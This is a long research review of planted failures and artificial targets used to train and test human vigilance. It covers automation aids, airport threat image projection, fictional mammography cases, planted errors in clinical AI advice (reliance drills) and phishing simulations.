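A gap of five percentage points in checking may not explain a fourfold difference in errors, though. In an earlier experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 11 of the 18 people who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that contradicted it. So had 5 of the 11 who accepted one in the experiment with 88 students. When the researchers stopped the simulation and asked these five what they had seen, four could not recall it correctly. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal, though they had just looked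 at a display showing that it was much too low.

The researchers call this "looking but not seeing", and it resembles what Bainbridge observed about keeping logs. In the earlier experiment, people who noticed the diagnosis was wrong spent longer on each reading than they usually did, while those who accepted it did not. An instructor could detect the problem by asking trainees what the displays showed, as the researchers did, but not by checking only whether they opened the right ones.

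### How long the benefit lasts

The Berlin researchers followed the effect of a single failure for two hours at most. Students who had met an early failure made only two errors, both after 20 correct diagnoses and none after 5. This would fit a fading effect, but two people are far too few to show one. In the experiment by Sauer and colleagues, training created differences in trust that disappeared during a three-hour test a week later. Their finding about wrong diagnoses suggests that practice with missed faults still did not carry over to wrong diagnoses after a week, but it does not show that a benefit lasted.

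Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that such effects develop over months and years in real work, while an experiment has to compress them into hours. Their participants had also learned AutoCAMS only days before, and none of the Berlin experiments tested professional operators. An operator with ten years of experience has seen an aid be right thousands of times, and a few staged failures may do little to change that operator's habits. But experienced operators may also be quicker to see what a contradictory reading means.

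AFIRA failed in 2 of 10 training faults, a much higher rate than most real aids have. Trainees who took this rate as typical would trust a good aid too little, at least until they had used it for a while. Instructors can reduce this risk by telling trainees that failures will be much rarer at work. It is unknown whether telling them would weaken the training.

### Unannounced failures in flight simulators

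Airlines already do something similar in flight simulators, where pilots train at regular intervals, typically once or twice a year. In line-oriented flight training, a crew flies a complete trip in real time while the instructor introduces faults without saying what will go wrong or when. The crew has to notice and deal with each fault, and afterwards the instructor discusses the flight with them, including any faults they missed. The failures are harmless, and the training is repeated before too much time has passed.

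Many simulated emergencies, such as an engine fire, are faults that the aircraft's warning system reports correctly. They give pilots practice in handling a fault, but not in noticing one that the automation has missed or in doubting wrong advice. If the Berlin finding about specific failures applies to pilots, practice with engine fires will not make them check for faults more often when the alarm is silent.

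A study by Sarter and Schroeder, described by Manzey and colleagues, could provide a scenario for this training. Pilots dealt with ice building up on a simulated aircraft. One aid showed whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane, and another also recommended what to do. Both aids improved pilots' decisions when the information was right, but pilots did worse than without any aid when it was wrong, and the aid that recommended actions did more harm. The pilots mostly followed the wrong advice even though it contradicted what they could feel of the aircraft's movement. The study did not test whether practice with such errors would have helped.

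Pilots also know that something nearly always goes wrong in a simulator session, so the timing or type of failure surprises them more than the failure itself. On an ordinary flight, they have good reason to expect no failures. Instructors could run some sessions without failures, but simulator time is expensive and these sessions would give no practice in handling faults. In the Berlin experiments, the researchers also put participants on their guard by warning them that the aid could err, but many of those who had never seen it fail were still caught out.

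### Training people to use AI

The recent experiments with AI systems are relevant to this kind of training but do not test it directly. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer questions about science, logic and probability, and then discuss five of them with a chatbot before answering again. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for, so that it argued for the right one in all, half or none of the first four conversations.

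When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they later followed a chatbot 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Trainees may therefore learn nothing from errors planted in an AI's advice unless the instructor tells them about the errors afterwards.

In the first of the four experiments, a chatbot that was right only half the time did not persuade significantly fewer people than one that was always right, even with feedback. It did change their confidence less. The Berlin students, by contrast, learned from just two failures in ten. They could open readings that showed whether AFIRA was right, whereas the chatbot's users had been told not to look anything up. Practice with failures may help most when users can check the advice independently.

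*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed five studies with 1,074 participants. In one, the quality of an AI's chess advice suddenly dropped. People's performance fell sharply, then partly recovered over the next ten trials as they adapted. In another study, a tutorial on logical reasoning made people better at judging their own performance but did not improve the performance itself.

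*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a medical review, recommends training doctors with simulations that include intentionally wrong AI recommendations. It also recommends habits such as making one's own assessment first. The review does not test the simulations.

Any such training could also make people reject good advice. In a study of art judgements that Liu reanalysed, participants who were better at resisting misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct. Suppose training raises the share of wrong advice that people reject from 80% to 95%, roughly the improvement in the experiment with 88 students. If the AI is right 95% of the time on yes-or-no decisions, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the benefit disappears once the training also makes people reject an extra 1 in 127 pieces of correct advice.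 If the AI is right 99% of the time, an extra 1 in 660 is enough to cancel the benefit.

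## Artificial targets inserted into real work

Airports test their screeners during real work by occasionally adding the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and recording whether the screener finds it. The scores are a reasonable measure of how well screeners detect threats. The evidence that the method helps them find more real weapons is much weaker. A medical version would be harder to run.

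### Artificial signals in vigilance experiments

Psychologists began studying long watches over radar and similar displays in the 1940s. Detection in such tasks often gets worse after 15 to 20 minutes, according to Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. People also miss a larger share of signals when signals are rare, a finding that *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* credits to Baddeley and Colquhoun. Adding artificial signals was an obvious remedy, and C. H. Baker in 1960 and R. T. Wilkinson in 1964 were among those who tried it in monitoring and inspection tasks. People generally detected more of the real signals when artificial ones were added, especially if they learned how they had done on the artificial ones.

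The signals in most vigilance experiments lasted less than two seconds, so an observer who was distracted for a moment could miss one. A screener can study a bag for longer and has to decide about each bag. Lapses of attention therefore explain missed weapons less completely than missed radar blips, but targets are rare in both tasks.

### Threat image projection

Airports use a method called threat image projection, or TIP. The X-ray system stores images of bombs, guns, knives and other prohibited items. For about 1% to 4% of bags, it picks an item and merges its image into the X-ray of the bag at a random position. The screener inspects the combined image in the usual way and presses a button if it seems to contain a threat.

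When a screener flags an item in a bag, a message shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener has to inspect the bag again without it. If not, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) report in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* that a screener who overlooks a fictional item for too long gets a message about the miss. The system logs each hit and miss, and airports often calculate a hit rate for each screener every six months. Under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate is too low must take extra training.

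Some systems instead show a complete, prepared image of a bag containing a threat. This gives the airport more control over quality, but it works only where screeners can't see the real bags, as with hold luggage.

The feedback can mislead screeners. When a screener flags a bag that contains no projected image, the message is the same whether the bag is harmless or holds a real bomb. A screener who has seen bombs only as projections may be tempted to conclude from this message that the bag is safe. This is one reason airports also run covert tests, in which people try to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

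### The prevalence effect

TIP is meant to counter the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which people's miss rate was four times as high when 1% of images contained a target as when 50% did. People searching for rare targets also look at fewer objects and decide sooner that there is nothing to find, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

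Much of the effect resembles a change in an alarm's threshold. When targets are rare, people seem to demand stronger evidence before they report one, so they also raise fewer false alarms. Artificial targets can lower the threshold again, which increases detections but also leads to more searches of passengers' bags.

Buser reports an experiment in which 71 professional screeners searched images, of which either 12.5% or 50% contained a threat. At the lower rate, they had fewer hits and fewer false alarms, while their ability to tell threats from harmless objects stayed about the same. They knew the rate in advance, but the effect took about 20 minutes to develop fully. Screeners apparently respond to how often they encounter threats, so reminding them that threats exist is unlikely to replace finding some.

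Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2013 with 125 newly trained US airport screeners, who searched simulated bags in five blocks as part of their final evaluation. In the first three blocks, at most 5% of bags contained a threat and the screeners got no feedback. In the fourth, half of the bags contained a threat and the screeners got feedback on every decision. The fifth block returned to the conditions of the first three. Screeners detected threats better in the fourth block than in the earlier ones, and some of the improvement carried over to the fifth. Because the screeners were new to the job, the study does not show how large the effect is after years at a checkpoint.

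The 1% to 4% that TIP provides is also far below 50%. Laboratory studies often use 2% as their example of low prevalence, so TIP raises the frequency of weapons from almost nothing to about the level at which these studies find the problem. That may still help, but experiments that compare 2% with 50% can't show that it does.

Screeners already find many forbidden items, such as oversized bottles of liquid, but this probably does little to keep them ready for a gun. Chen and Howe describe a 2007 laboratory study by Wolfe and colleagues in which showing a water bottle in 44% of images did not reduce misses of a gun that appeared in 1%. When the targets were tools, however, frequently showing one tool did help people find a rarer one. A TIP library therefore needs to include the kinds of weapon that matter most. Even then, each kind remains very rare, and Mitroff and Biggs found in *The ultra-rare-item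 effect* that people are especially prone to miss extremely rare items.

### Longer sessions at the screen

The EU limits screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image inspection, probably because of the old vigilance experiments. Half of the 71 screeners in Buser's experiment worked for 60 minutes without a break, and the others took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes. Neither group became worse at telling threats from harmless objects, but the screeners without breaks reported more distress.

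Buser and colleagues let 22 screeners at an international airport work for up to an hour at a time over four months. The screeners chose to stop after about 35 minutes on average. Their hit rate on more than 6,000 projected images fell over a session only when they had many bags to inspect per minute. Meuter and Lacherez had found that the hit rate at another airport fell by two percentage points in sessions of up to 30 minutes, but only when screeners inspected more than 5.4 images a minute.

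As a session went on, the screeners in the four-month study also decided faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search. This suggests they became more willing to pass a bag rather than less able to recognise a weapon. The same pattern appears when targets are rare, so fatigue and low prevalence may add to each other on a busy shift.

None of these studies shows how long screeners could stay vigilant without artificial targets. In the laboratory, at least one image in eight contained a threat, and both airports used TIP throughout. Screeners may have stayed vigilant longer than the vigilance experiments would predict partly because they kept finding targets.

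### What the scores measure

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million projected images that 728 screeners had inspected at a European airport over four years. They first asked how many images a reliable score requires. Reliability here is the share of the differences between screeners' scores that comes from real differences in performance, not from luck. If a score based on some number of images has reliability r, a score based on k times as many has reliability

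kr/[1 + (k − 1)r].

The data followed this formula closely. A common minimum is 0.7 for comparing groups and 0.8 or more for decisions about individuals.

| Reliability | Images needed per screener, first half-year | Images needed per screener, last half-year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

The numbers doubled because the average hit rate rose. When nearly everyone finds nearly every item, the scores no longer separate good screeners from weaker ones. In the last half-year, 82% of screeners had inspected too few images for their scores to reach a reliability of 0.8. The airport projected items onto 2.9% of bags, so a screener had to inspect about 3,450 bags to see 100 projected items.

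Even 100 images give only a rough estimate of one screener's hit rate. If the true rate is 80%, chance alone will produce scores between about 72% and 88% in most half-years. An airport that orders extra training for everyone who scores below 75% would sometimes pick screeners whose true rate is above that cutoff.

Buser and colleagues then compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests. Screeners found 79% of the real items in those tests, and those with better TIP scores did better. The odds of finding the item were about 1.46 times as high for each standard deviation increase in TIP score (the paper's text gives 1.48, but its table and coefficient give 1.46). At that rate, a screener one standard deviation above the average would find roughly 85% of items, and a screener one standard deviation below would find roughly 72%. Mitroff and colleagues had earlier found a moderate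 correlation in one set of data and none in another, so this much larger study is the best evidence that TIP scores reflect how well screeners detect real items.

The scores have two important weaknesses. Screeners found a larger share of projected items than of real ones, so a TIP score of 90% does not mean that a screener would stop 90% of real weapons. The system also recorded no usable false-alarm rate, so a screener can raise the score just by rejecting more bags. Some airports give staff a reason to do this by tying rewards or penalties to the score.

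The machines in this study had no automatic explosives detection, so the scores show how well screeners search unaided, not whether they check an aid's output. To measure that checking, an airport would have to look separately at threats that the detector fails to mark.

### How real the projected images look

Screeners sometimes recognise a projected image because it looks wrong. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images from an international airport. By their ratings, 24% of the images had visual flaws, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. The screeners also often found the scene implausible, such as a gun lying openly in a tray. At least one of these problems affected 34% of the images. The proportion was 8% when the system put the item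 in a bag and 65% when it put the item among loose objects in a tray.

If screeners learned to look for these flaws, they might score well and still miss real weapons. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested this with 83 other screeners, who searched the same 600 images with and without the projected item. Items that passed through other objects were no easier to find, perhaps because a screener has to notice the item before seeing that its position is impossible. Items lying at an odd angle to everything else were easier to find by about 6.5 percentage points. But such items appeared in about one image in six, so they raised the overall hit rate by only about one percentage point.

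The choice of bag matters more. Without the images of uncluttered bags, the detection rate was about ten points lower. A smuggler would presumably prefer a cluttered bag, so an airport could make its scores more realistic by projecting more items into cluttered bags.

### Motivation and the detection of real threats

Supporters of TIP also expect the feedback to motivate screeners, who would otherwise almost never learn whether they had missed something. Riz à Porta and colleagues base this on general research, which has found that feedback increases motivation and can improve performance on mental tasks. That research makes the claim plausible, but it is not evidence about screeners who are told several times a shift that they have found a fictional bomb. Feedback that can lead to compulsory retraining may also feel more like surveillance than encouragement.

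The most important claim is that TIP helps screeners find real weapons. *Can Radiologists Learn From Airport Baggage Screening?* treats this as established. Researchers who study TIP support the claim mainly with laboratory work on prevalence, not with a controlled comparison of checkpoints with and without TIP. The airport studies by Buser, Meuter and their colleagues can't provide that comparison, because every screener in them worked with TIP.

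The rising hit rate at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied is also inconclusive, because screeners may have become better at finding weapons in general or just more familiar with the ones in the airport's two image libraries. The libraries held about 2,000 images, showing about 500 different weapons from four angles each. An average screener inspected about 690 projected images a year and so saw each weapon about 1.4 times a year.

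A proper trial would switch TIP off for some screeners and use covert tests to compare them with the rest. If TIP raised detection from 79% to 84%, the airport would need about 940 covert tests in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming the increase. At the rate this airport produced usable tests, that would take more than six years. Many countries also require TIP, so an airport may not be free to switch it off.

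### Rare cancers

Radiologists who read screening mammograms also search for rare targets. In North America, about three or four in every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether this rarity makes radiologists miss cancers. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old cases, half with cancer and half normal, into the normal work of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. They added the cases slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of all cases. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one laboratory session.

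| | Normal clinical work (about 1% with cancer) | Laboratory session (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal cases wrongly reported | 20% | 27% |

In the laboratory, all six radiologists found seven of the 15 cancers that their group had missed in the clinic, and each of the other eight was found by at least one radiologist. The difference in wrongly reported normal cases could be due to chance. If both differences are real, the radiologists lowered their threshold for reporting a case and also became better at telling cancerous cases from normal ones. The second conclusion comes from modelling the two kinds of case as bell curves of equal width. With these error rates, the averages of the curves are about 1.4 standard deviations apart in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory.

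The clinic and the laboratory also differed in ways other than the frequency of cancer. Radiologists in the laboratory knew that they were in an experiment and had no other tasks. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. They also explain that a cleaner comparison is impossible, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their ordinary patients had cancer, and a laboratory experiment in which 1% of cases had cancer would require them to read thousands of normal cases.

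More detections would also mean more false alarms. Suppose three in every 1,000 women screened at a hospital have cancer, and its radiologists change from the clinical error rates to the laboratory ones. They would find about one more cancer for every 1,850 women screened, and would recall about 130 more healthy women for each additional cancer found. That might be acceptable, but the hospital could also change its recall threshold openly, without artificial targets.

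Cytologists, who examine cervical samples for abnormal cells, also miss more abnormalities when they are rare. In an experiment in Boston, they missed 17% of abnormal images when half of the images were abnormal and 30% when abnormal images were rare. For a group in South Wales, the figures were 27% and 42%. In the rare condition, 2% or 5% of the images were abnormal for both groups, so the experiment doesn't show what happens at the lower rates typical of real cervical screening.

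### Short bursts of common targets

A trainer can concentrate artificial targets in short bursts instead of spreading them thinly. In Wolfe's 2007 experiment, described by Chen and Howe, people searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage without feedback, and 2% of the images contained a target. Ten bursts of 40 images interrupted this search. In the bursts, half the images contained a target and people learned whether they had been right. They missed no larger a share of the rare targets than of the common ones. But they also raised more false alarms, so they had lowered their threshold for reporting a target without becoming better at telling targets from other objects.

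*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* says that only bursts, out of the seven remedies in that study, improved the detection of rare targets. Chen and Howe say that the frequent decoy tools improved it too. Both say that a second searcher and enforced slower responses did not help.

Bursts seem to work better for people trained in the task. According to Chen and Howe, both the cytologists and the new airport screeners became more willing to report a target after a burst and better at telling targets from other objects. But the effect wears off within a few dozen images, so a radiologist who reads a hundred mammograms in a session might need several bursts. In Wolfe's experiment, the bursts added 40% to the number of images.

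Chen and Howe therefore tried to keep targets common all the time. They simulated a practice used in the Australian state of Victoria, where two radiologists read every mammogram and a third settles disagreements. In their alternative, only one person read each image, and readers spent the time saved on images with artificial targets. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Participants knew about the artificial targets, because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists. They got feedback only on the images with artificial targets.

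When participants searched for a faint letter T, the artificial targets probably increased both hits and false alarms. When they searched for blurred ovals that looked more like tumours, false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and participants showed no sign of having become better at recognising targets. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial.

This result is less damaging to artificial targets than it first seems. The method was compared with a second reader, not with a single reader who saw no artificial targets, and it still produced at least as many hits. Most participants were students, and only 14 people did the initial searching in each experiment. But the additional false alarms are a serious problem in screening, where almost everyone is healthy.

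### Fictional patients on a worklist

The closest medical equivalent of TIP would add fictional patients to a radiologist's daily list. The number needed depends heavily on how common cancer has to seem, as shown below for 1,000 real mammograms that include three cancers.

| Share of all cases that show a cancer | Fictional cancers to add |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7 |
| 5% | 49 |
| 10% | 108 |
| 50% | 994 |

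Seven cases would be easy to fit in. *Can Radiologists Learn From Airport Baggage Screening?* suggests that the prevalence effect troubles radiologists only when fewer than 1% of cases are positive, so even seven might help. But the radiologists tested by Evans and colleagues still missed 30% of cancers when the share of positive cases was about 1%, and Evans and colleagues thought that raising the share from 0.3% to 1% was unlikely to change the effect. A hospital that wanted the benefit seen in laboratories might have to double its radiologists' workload.

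Hospitals could still use a small number of inserted cases to measure performance. In the mammography study, no radiologist reported recognising an inserted case, and Evans and colleagues suggest using the method for routine quality checks. A hospital would know the right answer for every inserted case, whereas the findings of reviews of past misses depend on whether the reviewer already knows that the patient later developed cancer. However, even a rough score for an individual radiologist requires 100 cases, which would take about two years at one inserted case a week.

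Creating the fictional cases takes more work than projecting an image of a gun into a suitcase. Evans and colleagues had to invent names, birth dates and record numbers, attach suitable medical histories and keep the results out of the official records. Nearly half of the cases also included earlier mammograms for comparison. The radiologist learned that a case was fictional only when trying to file a final abnormal report.

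Radiologists are divided on using fictional patients to monitor performance. *Can Radiologists Learn From Airport Baggage Screening?* reports a survey sent to 1,503 members of a US association of academic radiologists. Of the 153 who replied, 44% opposed the idea and 31% supported it. With a response rate of 10%, the exact split means little, but the reasons are informative. Among respondents, 89% worried about lost clinical time, 84% expected confusion when a radiologist tried to phone in an abnormal result, 72% were concerned about legal liability, and 63% thought radiologists would be distracted by wondering which patients were real.

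Whether fictional abnormal results caused confusion would depend on how soon someone acts on them. Radiologists in Evans's study read routine mammograms in batches hours or days after the examination, which left time to withdraw a fictional case before anyone acted on it. A radiologist who sees a brain haemorrhage on an emergency scan phones the treating doctor at once. The system would have to reveal that a haemorrhage was fictional before that call, or the doctor might leave another patient to look for one who doesn't exist.

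## Planted errors in clinical advice

A fictional patient on a radiologist's list tests how well the radiologist searches. To test whether doctors check an AI's advice, researchers have planted errors in it, and the doctors followed a large share of the wrong advice. A 2024 proposal, the reliance drill, is to plant such errors in ordinary work and correct the doctors who miss them. No published hospital trial seems to have tested this. A large trial of simulated phishing emails, a similar method, found that correcting the people who fell for them helped only slightly.

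### How often doctors follow wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. They made the first 10 suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

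| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. If these rates applied to the last 40 mammograms, the inexperienced group was right about 62% of the time, compared with 70% if it had always accepted the supposed AI's suggestion. It also failed to catch most of the wrong suggestions.

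These figures compare right advice with wrong advice, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done without any. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a study in which nine readers searched brain scans from 20 patients for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, once with an AI's markings and once without. Where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans as unremarkable without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. With so few readers, this is weak evidence that experience fully protects readers from wrong advice.

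Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard (2023), in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, tested a much larger group of 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treated hospital patients in 13 US states. They judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes in written cases of acute respiratory failure. According to Physician's Weekly, they assessed two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one.

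Standard predictions with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while biased predictions lowered it by 11.3, a loss about two and a half times as large as the gain. Of the 457 participants, 226 saw explanations of the predictions, according to The Hospitalist, but the explanations did not protect them from the biased predictions.

Doctors who have studied AI's weaknesses also follow wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from mid-2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

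Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for doctors who received sound advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points. If the errors had no effect on the other three cases, the gap in the affected cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the gap arose even though some doctors never looked at the advice. The trial doesn't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it.

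In a 2025 simulation of a more routine task, Biro and colleagues had 20 primary-care doctors review AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, as summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Four drafts contained errors. The doctors missed two thirds of these on average, and only one corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

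### Meeting an error is not the same as learning from it

These experiments measured over-reliance but did not test whether encountering wrong advice reduces it. Testing that would require comparing the later work of doctors who had encountered wrong advice with that of colleagues who had not. Errors alone may not help, because in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people learned to distrust a bad chatbot only when they saw the correct answers afterwards.

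Doctors may not be able to give themselves this feedback. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) had 185 medical students rank possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same. They seem to have known that the AI had changed their minds without knowing whether their answers had improved.

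The catch rates in these experiments may not apply to everyday practice either. In most of them, between a fifth and a half of the advice was wrong, while good clinical software makes errors less often. In a pilot of AI scribes, which write up consultations, 94.7% of notes had no serious errors and doctors signed nearly 15% without any edits, according to Medical Economics (2026). Doctors who rarely see errors could become complacent and catch fewer of them, but they also have a stronger reason to check advice about a real patient than about a written case.

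### The reliance drill

In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024), Hunter, Moulange and colleagues propose reliance drills as a test for over-reliance, which they define as trying to follow AI advice on a problem one would solve more effectively alone. Users pass if they recognise and reject the mistake planted in the AI's advice, and those who accept it may be over-reliant.

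The organisation first chooses an error, which should not be obvious but must make the advice worse than what the user would produce alone. If any mistake could harm a patient, a small error is enough. If speed also matters, the organisation has to judge how inaccurate a quick answer can be before a slower human answer is better. It can also plant errors of varying severity and see which ones users miss.

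Someone can plant an error by editing the AI's advice by hand or by instructing the AI to mislead the user. Hunter and colleagues demonstrated the second method with GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, using an exam question about a breathless woman with a widely split second heart sound, a sign of a hole between the heart's upper chambers. When instructed to mislead as convincingly as possible, the model attributed the sound to a narrowed valve and gave a short, plausible explanation. Without the instruction, it usually answered correctly.

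The next step is to assess the risk. An unannounced drill during real work gives the most realistic result but can do the most harm, so the choice depends on whether the organisation can stop the drill in time. Time pressure, irreversible decisions and a lack of other safeguards all favour a separate training exercise. In a hospital, a manager could time drills to avoid emergencies, or doctors could be allowed to suspend them. For nuclear command, Hunter and colleagues rule out drills in live systems.

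One proposed drill uses an AI that drafts doctors' emails to patients. The AI would insert a small piece of wrong medical information in about one draft in 1,000. The email system would block the doctor from sending anything during the drill, and a doctor who tried to send the draft would fail. Most such emails are not urgent, so a short delay would do little harm.

After the drill, investigators check whether the user followed the advice and repair any damage. They then correct the user, starting with an immediate warning. Users who keep failing might take a course on checking AI output. If many people fail, the organisation might add more safeguards to its decisions or, as an extreme measure, stop using the AI.

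A failed drill is weaker evidence of over-reliance than it looks, because the doctor might have made the same mistake alone. Suppose a doctor would get a share b of such cases right without help and accepts a share m of the planted errors. The share of drills in which the AI led the doctor to a worse answer is then at least

m − (1 − b).

If b is 80% and m is 50%, over-reliance explains at least 30 of the 50 failures in every 100 drills, but the doctor might have got up to 20 of the 50 wrong anyway. Moray and Inagaki's objection also applies, because a doctor who sensibly checks only some drafts thoroughly will fail many drills.

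### One draft in a thousand

A doctor who reviews 20 drafts a day, 220 days a year, would see four or five planted errors a year if one draft in 1,000 contained one. Airport screeners had to be tested on at least 159 projected images before their scores were reliable enough to support decisions about individuals. If planted errors distinguished between doctors about as well as those images distinguished between screeners, testing one doctor on 159 errors would take more than 35 years.

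But a hospital with 200 such doctors would run about 880 drills a year, enough to estimate their overall catch rate to within about three percentage points. At this rate, drills are much better for testing a hospital's review process than for identifying the over-reliant individual doctors Hunter and colleagues want to correct.

If 5% of the AI's drafts contain a natural error, planting one error per 1,000 drafts won't make it seem noticeably less reliable, because a doctor who reviews 1,000 drafts will encounter 50 natural errors and one planted one. Any increase in checking would have to come from the warning after a missed error, or from knowing that drills take place. If the AI made only one natural error in 10,000 drafts, planted errors would outnumber natural ones by ten to one. They could then change how reliable the AI seems, but most of the errors that doctors caught would be ones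 the hospital had planted.

### Harm to patients and to good judgement

Blocking an email keeps it from reaching patients, but a doctor who believed the false information in it might still repeat it on the phone or apply it to another patient before anyone explained the drill. Investigators therefore have to tell doctors what was wrong with the draft, even those who rejected it for some other reason.

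Employees may also become anxious if their employer could trick them at any moment, so Hunter and colleagues recommend monitoring mental health and morale. They foresee some users avoiding drills by turning to AI systems that the employer doesn't monitor. The hospital would then know less about its doctors' use of AI than before.

Overcorrection, where users start rejecting good advice, may be the most serious of these dangers. Suppose 5% of an AI's advice is as harmful as the biased predictions tested by Jabbour and colleagues, and the rest is as helpful as their standard predictions. A doctor who ignored all of it would avoid an average loss of about 0.6 percentage points in accuracy but give up a gain of about 4.2 points. Hunter and colleagues would use debriefings to explain that doctors should neither disregard AI nor trust it blindly. Whether an explanation can offset the experience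 of being tricked is an open question.

### The missing trial

Hunter and colleagues conclude that drills should become standard practice, but acknowledge that organisations may first want evidence that drills work. They outline a trial in which at least about 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult multiple-choice questions in an hour. One group would work alone, another would have AI advice, and a third would have the same advice plus one or two planted errors on questions that didn't count. The third group would learn how it had done on those questions before continuing.

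The researchers would count the questions that more people answered correctly without AI than with it, and check whether the drill reduced that count. They would also compare total scores, because a lower score after the drill would suggest overcorrection. An optional fourth group would see the planted errors without feedback, to help show whether the errors or the corrections mattered.

With 50 students per group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in average scores of about 0.56 standard deviations. It could easily miss a smaller benefit. It would not measure whether the effect lasts beyond an hour. The students would also expect to be tested, unlike a doctor answering emails.

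No published hospital trial appears to have compared doctors who experienced planted-error drills with doctors who did not. The closest study is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, in which 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors, but both groups received them, so the study did not test whether planted errors keep doctors vigilant. It used the errors to test a different remedy, which showed doctors ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average of three language models.

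Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging for aids that show their uncertainty, as Dell'Acqua suggested. But the result may overstate the benefit in practice, since the three models may detect planted errors more easily than their own.

### Simulated phishing emails

Hunter and colleagues present the phishing simulations that many employers already run as a model for reliance drills. A phishing email tricks its recipient into clicking on a harmful link or revealing a password. In a simulation, the employer sends staff a fake one and shows training material to anyone who clicks.

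Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed a randomised trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. Each employee received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. Employees knew that simulations took place, but not when. Those who clicked saw one of four kinds of training page or, in the control group, an error page that didn't mention phishing.

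Across the ten emails, the control group clicked about 13.8% of the time, and the training groups averaged 1.7 percentage points less. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small compared with the difference between emails. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had passed the first seven tests and failed the eighth.

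Few employees learned much from the training pages. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Employees who completed an interactive session were 19% less likely to fail later tests than those who were given one but did not finish it, though this may partly reflect who chooses to finish. Employees who completed several static pages did worse than others, perhaps because only people who keep clicking can complete several.

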